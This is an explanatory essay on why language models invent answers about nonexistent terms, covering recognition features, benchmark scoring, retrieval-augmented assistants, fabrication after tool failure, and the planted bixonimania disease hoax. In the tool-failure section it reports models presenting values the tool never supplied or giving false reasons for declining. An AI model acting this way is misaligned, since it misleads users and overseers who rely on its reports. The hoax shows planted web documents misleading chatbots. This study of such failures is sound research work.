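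This evidence has limits. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan, although a simple version of the account predicts that it would. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, and Ferrando and colleagues added directions about twice as large as the internal state they altered. Their effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in the 2B model. All of these are small models from 2024, and the largest models of 2026 may work differently.

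This circuit could explain why a model defines a term whose existence it would deny. Whether a model recognises a name should depend mostly on the name, so the recognition signal is probably similar for "Is X a real term?" and "What does X mean?", and the difference must arise in how the model uses it. For the first question, unfamiliarity leads directly to an ordinary answer, "no". For the second, it has to outweigh everything that favours writing a definition, much as the apology for Batkin had to outweigh the features that favour naming a sport. This is my interpretation of the circuit, and neither group of researchers tested it on invented terms.

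Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma a more direct question, "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", varying the name and type of entity. Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for names it didn't know. Steering shifted its answers in the expected direction, though only slightly for unknown names, so the features have some influence on explicit questions too. The lean towards "yes" looks like the opposite of what PhantomBench found for existence questions, but this question isn't as neutral as "Does X exist?" because "the player Wilson Brown" assumes that there is such a player.

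### New names built from familiar parts

"Levamisole" and "dermatitis" are both familiar words, and every word in "you can't lick a badger twice" is common. The recognition account allows two outcomes for such combinations. If the parts activate known-entity features, the default refusal should switch off and the model should invent something. If the model detects that the combination is new, it should decline.

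Ferrando and colleagues give some examples of the second outcome. The unknown-entity feature was active on "20 Angry Men", which is one number away from a famous film, on the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", and on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan". But they chose these examples to illustrate the feature, so the examples don't show how often it is active on a near miss. In the Karpathy case, by contrast, a partial match with something familiar was enough for the model to answer.

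PhantomBench doesn't settle the question either. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 26.4% of meaning questions about invented terms and 7.9% of those about invented entities, while Qwen 3 8B showed the opposite pattern, failing on 9.1% for terms and 15.9% for entities. Both lists also consist largely of recombined pieces. A better test would compare terms made of real words, like "levamisole dermatitis", with blends such as "Airsicol", measuring how active the known-entity features are on each name before asking the model what it means. If the account is right, the model should invent definitions more often when those features are more active, even though none of the names refers to anything real.

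I suspect that fake proverbs need a separate explanation. Both studies looked at names of people, songs and the like, and a proverb contains no name for an unfamiliar-name feature to detect. A model can also work out a meaning from the proverb's words, so the features that favour an explanation have plenty of input. Nobody has yet traced how a model processes a fake proverb.

Even a perfect recognition signal would not detect nonexistence. Ferrando and colleagues tested their features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the unknown-entity features were more active on them, as expected, even though the songs exist. The signal therefore supports "I don't know it" at most, and a model that instead answers "there is no such thing" will sometimes deny something real. This fits Jung and Gonen's finding that models' abstention rates on invented concepts track their rates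 on rare real ones.

### Why guessing pays

Models sometimes answer even when their internal state contains a sign that the answer may be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues studied questions that an earlier Gemma chat model had answered instead of declining. They found one feature whose activity, measured before the answer began, could be used to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Given one of each, this measure would identify the wrong one about 73% of the time. That is far from reliable, but it raises the question of why the model still answered.

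Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing. They compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a student who doesn't know the answer should always guess.

The argument is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and abstaining earns 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

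p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−k) = p − k(1 − p)

Answering is worthwhile when this is at least as good as the 0 for abstaining:

p − k(1 − p) ≥ 0, so p(1 + k) ≥ k, so p ≥ k/(k + 1)

A model that is 30% confident should answer when errors carry no penalty (k = 0), because the threshold is 0 and a guess earns 0.3 points on average. With k = 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%, and the model should abstain because a guess earns 0.3 − 4 × 0.7 = −2.5 points on average. At 30% confidence, abstaining is better whenever the penalty exceeds about 0.43 points.

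Kalai and colleagues apply the same rule in reverse, choosing a confidence threshold t and then setting the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, which doesn't match its own formula.) They want existing tests to state the threshold in their instructions, so that one model can adapt to different thresholds. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though under its grading guide, admitting ignorance might still score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

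Their mathematical setup has one correct answer per question, plus "I don't know", so it needs adjusting for invented terms. Suppose a model's evidence gives a 40% chance that a term is real and a 75% chance of defining it correctly if so. A definition is then correct with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, while "there is no such term" is correct with probability 0.6. If a test accepts the second reply, that reply has the higher expected score even without penalties for wrong answers. But if all the terms in the test are real, "there is no such term" never earns a point, and a model tuned on such tests learns to give the definition. An existence question differs because "no" is an ordinary answer that can earn a point. On this extension of the argument, scoring alone could produce the gap between the two questions, even if the rules of conversation played no part.

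The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Kalai and colleagues prove that certain scoring rules favour guessing and show that popular benchmarks use such rules, but they do not train models under different rules and compare how much the models invent. Others have since tried changing the rewards used in training. Developers also face much the same benchmarks, so we might expect their models to behave similarly. Yet Gemma 3 12B failed on PhantomBench's meaning questions more than three times as often as Gemma 2 9B, although both come from Google and are subject to the same public leaderboards.

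Developers also try to reduce hallucination by encouraging refusals in training. Ferrando and colleagues point out that the Gemma 2 report mentions training data with this purpose. Kalai and colleagues accept that such efforts help, but expect them to have limited success as long as the main tests penalise refusals.

### Does the statistics reach names that never occur in training?

Scoring can explain only why the problem survives later training. In a second argument, about where the problem comes from, Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model (one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant) will make errors even if every document it learned from is true.

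The argument starts from the task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A model that generates text can also do this sorting, by treating statements to which it gives a high probability as valid. If it sorts badly, it must also generate errors. More exactly,

generation error ≥ 2 × (sorting error) − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ

where δ measures miscalibration, a mismatch between the probability that the model gives to a group of statements and how often they occur in the training distribution. The standard training objective tends to keep δ small. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, no pattern separates true statements from false ones, so sorting is hard and errors follow.

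For these arbitrary facts, the paper also derives a lower bound on the error rate from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once, not counting those answered with "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear once in training, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts several corrections from this bound. One of them shrinks as the number of training examples grows, and it alone is about 12 percentage points with a million examples but about half a point with a billion, so the simple version holds for very large collections.

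The singleton rate is useful because it estimates how much remains unseen. Alan Turing devised the method, which is based on the idea that if many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that have not appeared at all. The theorem therefore applies to names that never occur in the training data, provided they belong to the same population as the names that do. For example, it applies to an obscure real person whose birthday no document recorded.

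The theorem does not cover invented terms, because it assumes that every question has a correct answer that the training process could have sampled, and "entermolecule chemistry" has no correct definition to sample. The singleton rate therefore gives no lower bound on how often a model will define the term. Kalai and colleagues treat questions unlike the training data separately, as distribution shift, with the example of whether a pound of feathers weighs more than a pound of lead. They say that such questions may cause errors but prove nothing about how many. A weaker point still applies to invented terms, which is that a model that imitates text well has learned what definitions look like but has no pattern that would mark this one as false.

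Theorists also disagree about what counts as false. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 version of the framework, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, has no notion of truth beyond the documents. A statement is a fact if the document source can produce it, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain. This definition correctly classes an invented definition as a hallucination, but it also classes a true statement that Wikipedia omits as one, much as a grounding violation can be true. The 2024 version covered only text generated without a question, whereas the 2025 paper added questions and replies of "I don't know".

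Even so, an assistant does not have to invent definitions. Kalai and colleagues note that a system would never hallucinate if it looked up a fixed list of questions in a database, did sums on a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know". Such a system would be a bad model of human text, which is why the argument applies to base models but not to everything developers build from them.

### Whether the explanations compete

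These accounts mostly describe different stages of the same failure, and the Batkin example shows how they could fit together. Learning to predict text teaches the base model to name a sport for any name that seems to need one. Further training adds a default refusal, which a familiar name switches off. Scoring then influences how familiar a name must be for the model to answer. A question that assumes the thing exists makes an answer more likely, whether because the model has learned something about conversation or because definitions usually follow such questions in text.

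The two accounts do conflict over what later training does. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, later training seems to have made declining the default, which we would not expect if graders simply taught models to guess. Kalai and colleagues could reply that Anthropic trained against the incentive to guess, or that the default matters little if a vaguely familiar name can override it. The second reply could be tested by training one copy of a model with a penalty for wrong answers and another without, then measuring how active the known-entity features must be before each copy stops declining. If the scoring account is right, the copy trained with the penalty should need stronger activation. If both copies stop declining at the same point, the problem is probably in recognition itself, and changing the scores would do little to prevent invented definitions of a term like "levamisole dermatitis".

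## What does retrieval change when the documents do not contain the thing asked about?

The models discussed so far mostly answered from parametric knowledge. A retrieval-augmented assistant also has documents to read, which should make an invented term easier to handle because the assistant can report that the documents don't mention it. But this works only if the model can recognize that the evidence is missing when it writes its answer. Missing evidence is easy to overlook because most search systems return the nearest passages they have, even if none of them is relevant.

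### One question, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer runs a help assistant whose knowledge base is its product manuals. A customer asks, "How do I turn on Quiet Rinse on my D40 dishwasher?" The D40 has a quiet night programme and a setting for rinse aid, but no feature called Quiet Rinse.

The assistant first turns the question into a search query. It may use the customer's own words or have the model write something shorter, such as "activate Quiet Rinse D40". Both versions presuppose that the feature exists, and no step so far has checked whether it does.

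The search then compares the query with the passages in the knowledge base. BM25, a standard keyword search method, scores a passage on each query word it contains and gives rarer words more weight. "Quiet" and "rinse" both occur in the manual, so the pages on the night programme and the rinse aid score well. A search for the exact phrase would find nothing, but BM25 scores the words separately. Even if the query contains a blend such as "Airsicol", which matches no word at all, passages can still score on the other words in the question.

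Many assistants search by embeddings instead. A model converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers, and the search compares the lists, often by cosine similarity:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q and d are the lists for the query and the passage, treated as vectors. The value is higher when they point in similar directions. Every passage gets a value, so this kind of search has no built-in "no matches" result.

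The assistant then ranks the passages and keeps a fixed number, perhaps eight. An unusually low top score may be a sign that the documents don't contain the thing asked about, but the ranking shows only which passages are closest, and even the closest may be useless. A minimum score would help, but it is hard to set because a question about an invented name made of familiar words can score as high as one about a real feature that the manual describes in different terms.

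Next, the assistant puts the passages into the prompt. Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025), in *ELOQ*, used a basic prompt that contained a document, the question and an instruction to answer from the document. It included no search score and did not mention that the document might lack the answer. With a prompt like this, the only remaining sign of the problem is that "Quiet Rinse" appears nowhere in the passages, and the model has to notice that for itself. (Commercial products differ in what they tell the model to do when the passages fall short.)

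If the model detects that the manual pages it found don't mention Quiet Rinse, it can say so and ask whether the customer means the night programme. If it doesn't, it might write, "Hold the Rinse button for three seconds until the moon symbol appears." The button and symbol could both be real and come from pages the assistant links to, which would make this mistake harder to spot than the swan proverb's links to Hurricane Milton.

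### When the search finds nothing

The easiest case is a search that returns nothing. Jung and Gonen remark that the current chat versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude search the web before answering, and that this often helps them abstain on invented concepts, which they think is probably because the search finds no matches. The observation is informal and comes without figures, but it is plausible. An empty result more or less settles whether the thing exists, and the models in PhantomBench handled that question better than the question of what the thing means.

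Jung and Gonen give three reasons why web search does not settle the matter:

- A rare term may return a few matches, and a model that learned little about it in training can still hallucinate.
- Searches in languages other than English may find too little about real things, so that models abstain on those as well.
- Many assistants cannot search the web because of privacy, safety or cost, and these restrictions are common in high-stakes fields such as health and national security.

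The second reason is that search could make a model abstain too often, improving its score on invented terms but making it less useful to a speaker of, say, Persian.

An empty search result also has to affect the answer. It did not when Google explained invented phrases on the same pages that reported no exact matches for them.

### When the search finds something close

A passage that is on the right subject but lacks the answer is a harder case. Peng and colleagues call a question out-of-scope if it looks relevant to a document that cannot answer it. They produced about 10,000 such questions from news articles published in 2024. A language model listed an article's claims, then repeatedly hid a third of them and guessed replacements from the rest. Guesses that the article did not support became questions. One question was how Justin Jefferson's catching ability had influenced the Minnesota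 Vikings' decision to draft him in 2020, but the article was about injuries in the 2024 season.

These questions don't always contain a false premise, since Jefferson did join the Vikings in that draft. But like the Quiet Rinse question, they ask for something plausible that the document doesn't contain.

Peng and colleagues used five methods to search their 2,000 articles with these questions. Each question's own article, which lacked the answer, ranked first for 46% to 56% of the questions and in the top ten for 75% to 85%. BM25 ranked it first least often, and an embedding model that led several search benchmarks did so most often. A better search method can therefore make this problem worse, because it is better at finding passages on the right subject. However, Peng and colleagues checked each question only against its own article, so some of the answers may have been elsewhere in the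 collection.

The researchers then gave models the article and the question to see whether they would recognise that the article did not contain the answer. With the basic prompt, GPT-3.5 did so for 13.9% of questions and Llama 3.3 70B for 71.0%. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the figures rose to 61.1% and 92.0%. The paper attributes the gain to the reasoning, but much of it may have come from another instruction in the same prompt, which told the model to state explicitly if the document could not answer the question.

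These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are historical. In a further experiment, Peng and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal states of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and it detected out-of-scope questions better than the same models did when prompted. This suggests that a model's internal states can indicate that information is missing even when its output doesn't, much as Gemma's internal features distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones. But the comparison favours the classifier, which was trained on thousands of labelled examples. The prompt asked only whether the question mentioned people, places or other entities missing from the document, and a question can be unanswerable without mentioning any.

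### Does searching make models abstain less?

ELOQ gave every model a document, so it can't show what the same model would have done without one. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. They assembled 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because the answer is unknown, the question is underspecified or its premise is false. They paired each unanswerable question, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", with a similar answerable one, such as "How many cubs does a tiger give birth to?"

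Nine models answered the questions with and without search. With search, a model could query an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia up to ten times per question. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies and agreed with human annotators 84% of the time. The table shows the results, in per cent, for the false-premise questions and their answerable counterparts.

| Model | Abstains on false premise: no search | With search | Answers counterpart correctly: no search | With search |
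|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4 | 61.1 | 54.7 | 67.2 |
| o4-mini | 65.3 | 60.0 | 57.8 | 68.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 63.2 | 65.8 | 58.3 | 67.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B Instruct | 69.3 | 68.2 | 55.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B Thinking | 63.5 | 65.1 | 57.3 | 69.3 |
| Hermes 3 3B | 83.4 | 33.7 | 24.0 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.7 | 64.2 | 41.1 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4 | 62.7 | 56.2 | 68.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 67.9 | 65.3 | 52.1 | 62.5 |
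| Mean | 69.6 | 60.7 | 50.8 | 65.3 |

On average, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions by 14.5 points and lowered abstention on the false premises by 8.9 points. Xie and colleagues conclude that search harms abstention, but the size of the harm depends heavily on two small models. Abstention fell by almost 50 points for Hermes 3 3B and by 13.5 for Llama 3.2 3B. Without them, the mean fall is 2.4 points, or about four or five questions per model, and two of the remaining seven models abstained slightly more with search. Search seems to have been worthwhile for the larger models, since it added about 11 points of accuracy with only a small drop in abstention.

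Mean abstention also fell in the other two categories, from 65.0% to 60.4% when the answer was unknown and from 27.7% to 22.0% when the question was underspecified, as in "What is the capital of Georgia?" An earlier study, *Sufficient Context* (2024), found that passages insufficient to answer a question can increase the number of wrong answers.

When a question is underspecified, the most useful reply is often a clarifying question. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested models on ambiguous questions and found that they could recognise the ambiguity but rarely asked for clarification. Retrieved passages improved their answers to both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. Retrieval still can't replace asking, because an accurate page about the night programme doesn't show what the customer meant by Quiet Rinse.

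### Why the passages matter more than the search

Xie and colleagues also had a language model label retrieved documents as positive if they seemed to support an answer and negative if they indicated that the question had no answer, for instance by contradicting the premise. For an unanswerable question, a positive document is therefore misleading. The six models in this analysis abstained on 16% to 20% of the unanswerable questions when a search returned only positive documents, and on 89% to 99% when it returned only negative ones.

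The difference is large, but the experiment did not assign documents to questions at random. Questions with many negative documents may simply be easier, because the model probably already knew the facts in those documents, such as that tigers are mammals. Xie and colleagues tested the effect more directly by adding ten artificial negative documents per question to the collection. Mean abstention rose by only 3.6 points, from 50.2% to 53.8%. They suggest that the added documents ranked too low to reach the model, or that the many positive documents outweighed them.

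Negative documents made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved for unanswerable questions. For invented terms, the share must usually be close to zero. A dishwasher manual lists the features the machine has, and nobody writes a page to deny that Quiet Rinse is one of them. The badger phrase is a rare exception because articles have since debunked it. Documents about tigers can at least contradict the idea that tigers lay eggs, so the test may understate the difficulty with invented terms.

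Results from different collections also suggest that passages on nearly the right subject reduce abstention more than irrelevant ones do. When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of non-Wikipedia web pages, mean abstention hardly changed (50.1% against 50.2%), but with live web search it fell to 46.5%. Irrelevant pages may make the lack of an answer easier to detect, while the open web has something that looks like an answer to almost any question.

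### The cost of continuing to look

Xie and colleagues use "over-searching" to mean continuing to search after further searches have stopped improving the results. When they raised the number of searches o4-mini could make from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and peaked at around seven, while its abstention rate on unanswerable questions kept falling. One possible reason is that a model treats each failed search as a sign that it should search again, even when the failure is the best available evidence that the term doesn't exist.

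To measure the waste, they calculate a cost for each question:

cost = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

They then divide the total by the number of correct replies, counting a justified abstention as correct. A reply of 200 tokens, written after two searches that returned 4,000 tokens of text, counts as 200 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,200. On the false-premise questions and their counterparts, search raised the mean total per correct reply from 301 to 730. For most models, totals were highest when the model answered a question it should have declined.

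GPT-4o-mini was also less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after it had received several answerable ones. A run of unanswerable questions did not have this effect. This is a problem for a help desk, where a customer may ask three answerable questions about a dishwasher before asking about Quiet Rinse.

Simple instructions helped more than the extra documents did. In a test of six models with search, telling the models they could abstain raised mean abstention on unanswerable questions from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable ones from 71.4% to 69.9%. Giving examples of good abstentions raised abstention further, to 63.4%, with accuracy at 69.6%, but the models still answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

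### When the tool fails

A search can also fail because the server is down or the reply arrives damaged. The assistant should then say that the search failed, not that it found no record.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,024 requests for exact values held in 16 fictional company systems, such as a bank account balance or a product's stock level. The model had to call a tool, which always returned something unusable. The main results cover Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 688 requests that fell within the tool's stated purpose.

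The paper counts two kinds of reply as dishonest. In one, the model presents a value that the tool did not supply. In the other, it declines but gives a false reason, such as a lack of permission. With a prompt telling the model to base its answer on the tool's output, 14.1% of replies were dishonest by this definition. The rate varied greatly with the type of failure:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies (%) |
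|---|---|
| Server error or timeout, reported as an error | 0.0 |
| "OK", but the value cut off | 3.5 |
| "OK", but no data | 8.1 |
| "OK", but the needed field missing | 14.0 |
| "OK", but the data out of date or unavailable | 18.6 |
| "OK", but the value corrupted | 23.3 |
| "OK", but the value redacted | 45.3 |

The model never misreported a failure when the tool returned an error. When the tool reported success but returned no usable value, the model had to notice this from the content, and it often didn't. Similarly, in the dishwasher example, a search that returns "No matches" has clearly failed, while one that returns eight passages about rinse aid looks successful.

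The highest figures need some care because the paper also counts a reply as a fabrication if it repeats the damaged content. Both "The balance is [REDACTED]" and "The balance is $4,182.30" count, although only the second would mislead anyone, and the paper does not give separate rates for the two. The row with no data is the closest to an invented feature, and its 8.1% rate is seven replies out of 86. Even in that row, a reply that reads missing data as "zero" counts as a fabrication.

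Sethi and colleagues also tested the standard prompts from three popular toolkits for building assistants, and found dishonest rates between 12.1% and 24.7%. None of the nine toolkits they inspected includes instructions for handling a tool error or an unusable result. They instructed the model to write a status line before its answer, either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", and briefly explained when to use the second. This reduced dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.9%. Instructions only to check the tool's output were less effective, with rates of 4.5% and 6.5%. They attribute the status line's effect to its giving the model an explicit alternative to answering. This explanation fits the effect of the prompts in the other two studies.

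Every tool call in the experiment failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. The results therefore don't show how often the status line would make a model reject a good tool result. The main results also come from one model, scored by a judge from the same family, and the researchers checked the judge on only 30 replies. However, three other models also fabricated more when told to rely on the tool.

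### When the definition exists but the search misses it

Even a search that works can miss a definition that is in the documents. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a distribution contract that defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Under the contract's definition, the distributor need not report misuse of a similar name that isn't on the list. GPT-5.6 Terra got this wrong when it saw only the reporting clause and right when it also saw the definition.

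Wu and Xiao tested several search methods on a collection of commercial contracts. Each method returned eight passages, which included the definition a question needed only 29% to 44% of the time. A question often resembles a clause that uses the term more than it resembles the clause that defines it, which may be why search ranks the wrong clause higher.

This case can be indistinguishable from Quiet Rinse to the model, because in both it receives passages on the right subject but no definition. A term's absence from eight passages is therefore poor evidence that it is missing from the knowledge base, and even weaker evidence that it doesn't exist.

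Familiar words with new meanings led to more errors than made-up words in a test by Wu and Xiao. In a set of artificial company documents, they gave some common words new meanings, made up other words and left a third group with their usual meanings. They then asked models multiple-choice questions without showing the definitions. GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% wrong for redefined common words, 12.7% for made-up words and 4.2% for words with their usual meaning. DeepSeek V4 Flash had higher error rates in the same order. Unlike a made-up word, a redefined common word such as "Trademarks" doesn't look as if it needs a definition.

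Asking again doesn't reliably expose the mistake. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 questions wrong, and on 93 of them it repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. For redefined common words, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones.

Having the model write its own definition first doesn't help much either. DeepSeek's accuracy on the artificial documents was 69.9% with no definition, 96.6% with the real one and 70.8% with one it wrote from general knowledge. Using its own definitions corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 correct answers wrong. An invented definition can therefore do harm even if the user never sees it, because the model reasons from it.

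The results on real contracts were weaker. Supplying the definition raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%, correcting 163 answers but making 83 correct ones wrong. Some of the questions are also faulty. A language model drafted the questions and answers, and when two other models checked 20 of the contract questions, both agreed with the stored answer on only 13. The questions offered four options and no way to decline, so the experiment can't show whether a model would have abstained when it lacked a definition.

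Looking up defined terms separately can improve on relying on them to rank among the nearest passages. In a test on 1,200 contract questions, retrieval alone gave 82.1% accuracy, and adding the definition of each term the system detected raised it to 88.2%. The dishwasher manufacturer could do something similar with a complete list of its feature names. If Quiet Rinse isn't on the list, the assistant can justifiably say that the D40 has no such feature, which it couldn't establish from the eight nearest passages.

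## What happens when a document or a clinical note vouches for something invented?

Suppose someone posts a web page explaining how to use Quiet Rinse, the dishwasher feature that doesn't exist. An assistant that searches the web may find that page and little else, because nobody else uses the name. The search no longer comes back empty, so the assistant loses its best sign that the term is invented. A team in Sweden did much the same with an invented disease.

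### Bixonimania

In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a doctoral researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania. It was supposedly caused by blue light from screens, and its symptoms were irritated, discoloured eyelids. She wanted to see whether language models would absorb a condition that was in no database and repeat it as knowledge. Fanpage.it's *Il caso della bixonimania, la malattia inesistente* explains that she chose a name any doctor should recognise as fake, because mania is a psychiatric term.

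The team published two blog posts on Medium and then two preprints (papers that have not gone through peer review) on SciProfiles, an academic network that knew about the experiment. The preprints were full of signs that they were fake. Their author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, was invented, and his photograph was AI-generated. He supposedly worked at the fictitious Asteria Horizon University in the fictitious Nova City, California. The acknowledgements mentioned Starfleet Academy, and one of the funders was the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. The text also stated that the paper and its fifty participants were made up.

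Most accounts of what followed rely on a report that Nature published in April 2026. Dnews' *Ερευνήτρια στη Σουηδία εξαπάτησε την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account, gives these dates:

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March | The two Medium posts appear |
| 13 April | Microsoft's Copilot calls bixonimania an intriguing and relatively rare condition; Google's Gemini blames blue light and recommends seeing an eye doctor |
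| 26 April | The first preprint appears |
| 27 April | Perplexity, an AI search engine, says that one person in 90,000 has it |
| 6 May | The second preprint appears |

If the dates above are right, Copilot and Gemini gave their answers about the invented illness 13 days before the first fake paper appeared, so two blog posts were apparently enough to produce them. The chatbots probably found the posts by searching, since four weeks is very little time for a new document to get into a model's training data and then into a released product. The usual account, however, is that fake papers fooled the chatbots. Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*, for example, says that chatbots described the illness as real within weeks of the two studies, and that the papers' professional format made them seem more trustworthy.

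*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at an Indian medical institute then cited the preprints as legitimate sources in an article in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal retracted the article after its editors learned that the illness was fictional. Until then, an assistant checking whether sources agreed could have found a peer-reviewed article that seemed to support the preprints but only repeated them.

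### Users who named the disease and users who didn't

Dnews reports two rather different failures. The chatbots gave some of their answers to people who had asked about bixonimania by name, and others to people who had only described symptoms, such as dark circles around the eyes.

A question that names the disease has a false premise, and a model can accept that premise without having read anything about the disease, as the models in PhantomBench often did. Copilot's "intriguing and relatively rare" would fit almost any unfamiliar disease name, so it's weak evidence that the blog posts had any effect. Gemini's answer is better evidence because it mentioned blue light, which nothing in the word "bixonimania" suggests. Unless the user had mentioned screens, that detail almost certainly came from the posts.

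A question that gives only symptoms has no false premise, so training a model to reject false premises wouldn't help here. The user asks why their eyes are sore, and the chatbot brings up the nonexistent disease. It is hard to see how a model could produce a word that the team had just coined unless it had processed text that used it, so these answers are the strongest evidence that the documents caused the error. They are also worse for the user, who receives the invented disease as a possible diagnosis.

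The experiment doesn't show how often either failure happened, because the published answers are individual replies. It also had no control group. Testing a second invented disease, with nothing published about it, would have shown how many of the answers to users who named bixonimania would have occurred even if nothing had been published about bixonimania.

The chatbots' answers also changed over time. Straight Arrow News reported in *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* that in March 2026, Perplexity still described bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT said it was probably made up or a fringe label. By April, it added, AI platforms seemed to be identifying the condition as made up. OpenAI told reporters that its current models give safer and more accurate health information, and Google said the earlier answers came from older models.

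Both companies may be right, but since Nature's report, anyone who searches for bixonimania can find articles about the hoax. ChatGPT's doubtful answers in March came before that publicity, so they may reflect a better model. The improvement in April could just as easily have come from better search results, so it is weak evidence of how the same chatbots would handle a fake disease that no journalist has exposed.

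### Faithful to the source and still false

An answer is faithful to a source if the source supports it, and true if it describes the world correctly. Gemini's answer about blue light was false, but the blog posts presumably supported it, which is the reverse of the earlier answer about Canberra. An auditor who compared the blue light answer with the posts would find the cause stated there and pass the answer.

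This is why bixonimania differs from an invented definition like the one Google gave for the swan proverb. An instruction to stick to the sources would have addressed the problem with the proverb, but Gemini may have stuck to its sources on bixonimania. A grounding test only checks an answer against the documents, so a false answer can pass if the documents are false.

Both faults can occur in one answer. If Perplexity took its figure of one in 90,000 from the fake documents, the answer was faithful to them. If it made the figure up, a grounding check would catch the figure but could still pass the claim that the disease exists.

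The preprints complicate this because they included a disclaimer that they were made up. An answer presenting bixonimania as real could be faithful to a passage about symptoms but not to the paper as a whole, and the model may not receive the passage containing the disclaimer. Checking the answer against the entire paper should catch the problem in this case, but it wouldn't work if someone meant to deceive and left the disclaimer out.

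Assistants shouldn't dismiss every disease with so little written about it, because a real disease can also start out in one or two papers. A better reply would say what the assistant found: "The only descriptions I can find are two preprints by one author, at a university I can't trace. This doesn't appear to be an established diagnosis." To write that, the assistant has to look at who published a document as well as what it contains. It also has to check the premise against an independent source, such as a register of recognised diseases, because the same preprints would only confirm it.

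### A made-up test in a patient's notes

Users also paste documents into chatbots. A doctor might give a chatbot a patient's notes and ask what to do next, and the notes might contain a typing error or a line copied from the wrong record.

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested this under controlled conditions. They wrote 300 short case descriptions (vignettes) and had physicians validate them. Each contained one fabricated laboratory test, clinical or radiological sign, or medical condition. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* gives examples, including a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". Six models answered with default settings, with a cautionary prompt and with the temperature set to zero, producing 5,400 replies.

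The researchers counted a reply as a hallucination if it endorsed the fabricated detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. A reply passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged the detail as possibly wrong or did not mention it, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). A distilled (smaller, derived) version of DeepSeek did worst, hallucinating in more than 80% of cases with default settings. GPT-4o did best, at 53%.

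The caution told the model, in one line, that the information might be inaccurate. The table shows its effect and includes a later, similar test of GPT-5 from *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Hallucination rate without caution (%) | With caution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the six models | 66 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 65 | 7.67 |

Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* quotes a senior author as saying that the reminder cut errors "nearly in half". Errors fell by a third on average, though the reduction for GPT-4o was larger than the author described.

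Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Setting it to zero, so that the model always chooses the most likely word, brought no significant improvement. Randomness was therefore not the main cause of the hallucinations. For many vignettes, choosing the most likely words still produced a reply that accepted the fake.

Without the caution, GPT-5 accepted fabricated details more often than GPT-4o, but with it, GPT-5 accepted them in fewer than one case in twelve. Perhaps GPT-5 can often detect that a term is doubtful but doesn't act on this unless something in the prompt cues it to. That would resemble the gap in PhantomBench between models' results when asked whether a thing exists and when asked what it means.

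These rates may be less impressive than they look, because every vignette contained a fabrication. As with the status line for failed tool calls, a model that flagged everything as doubtful would have scored perfectly. A hospital would need to know how often the same line makes a model flag a rare but genuine blood test, which these rates don't measure.

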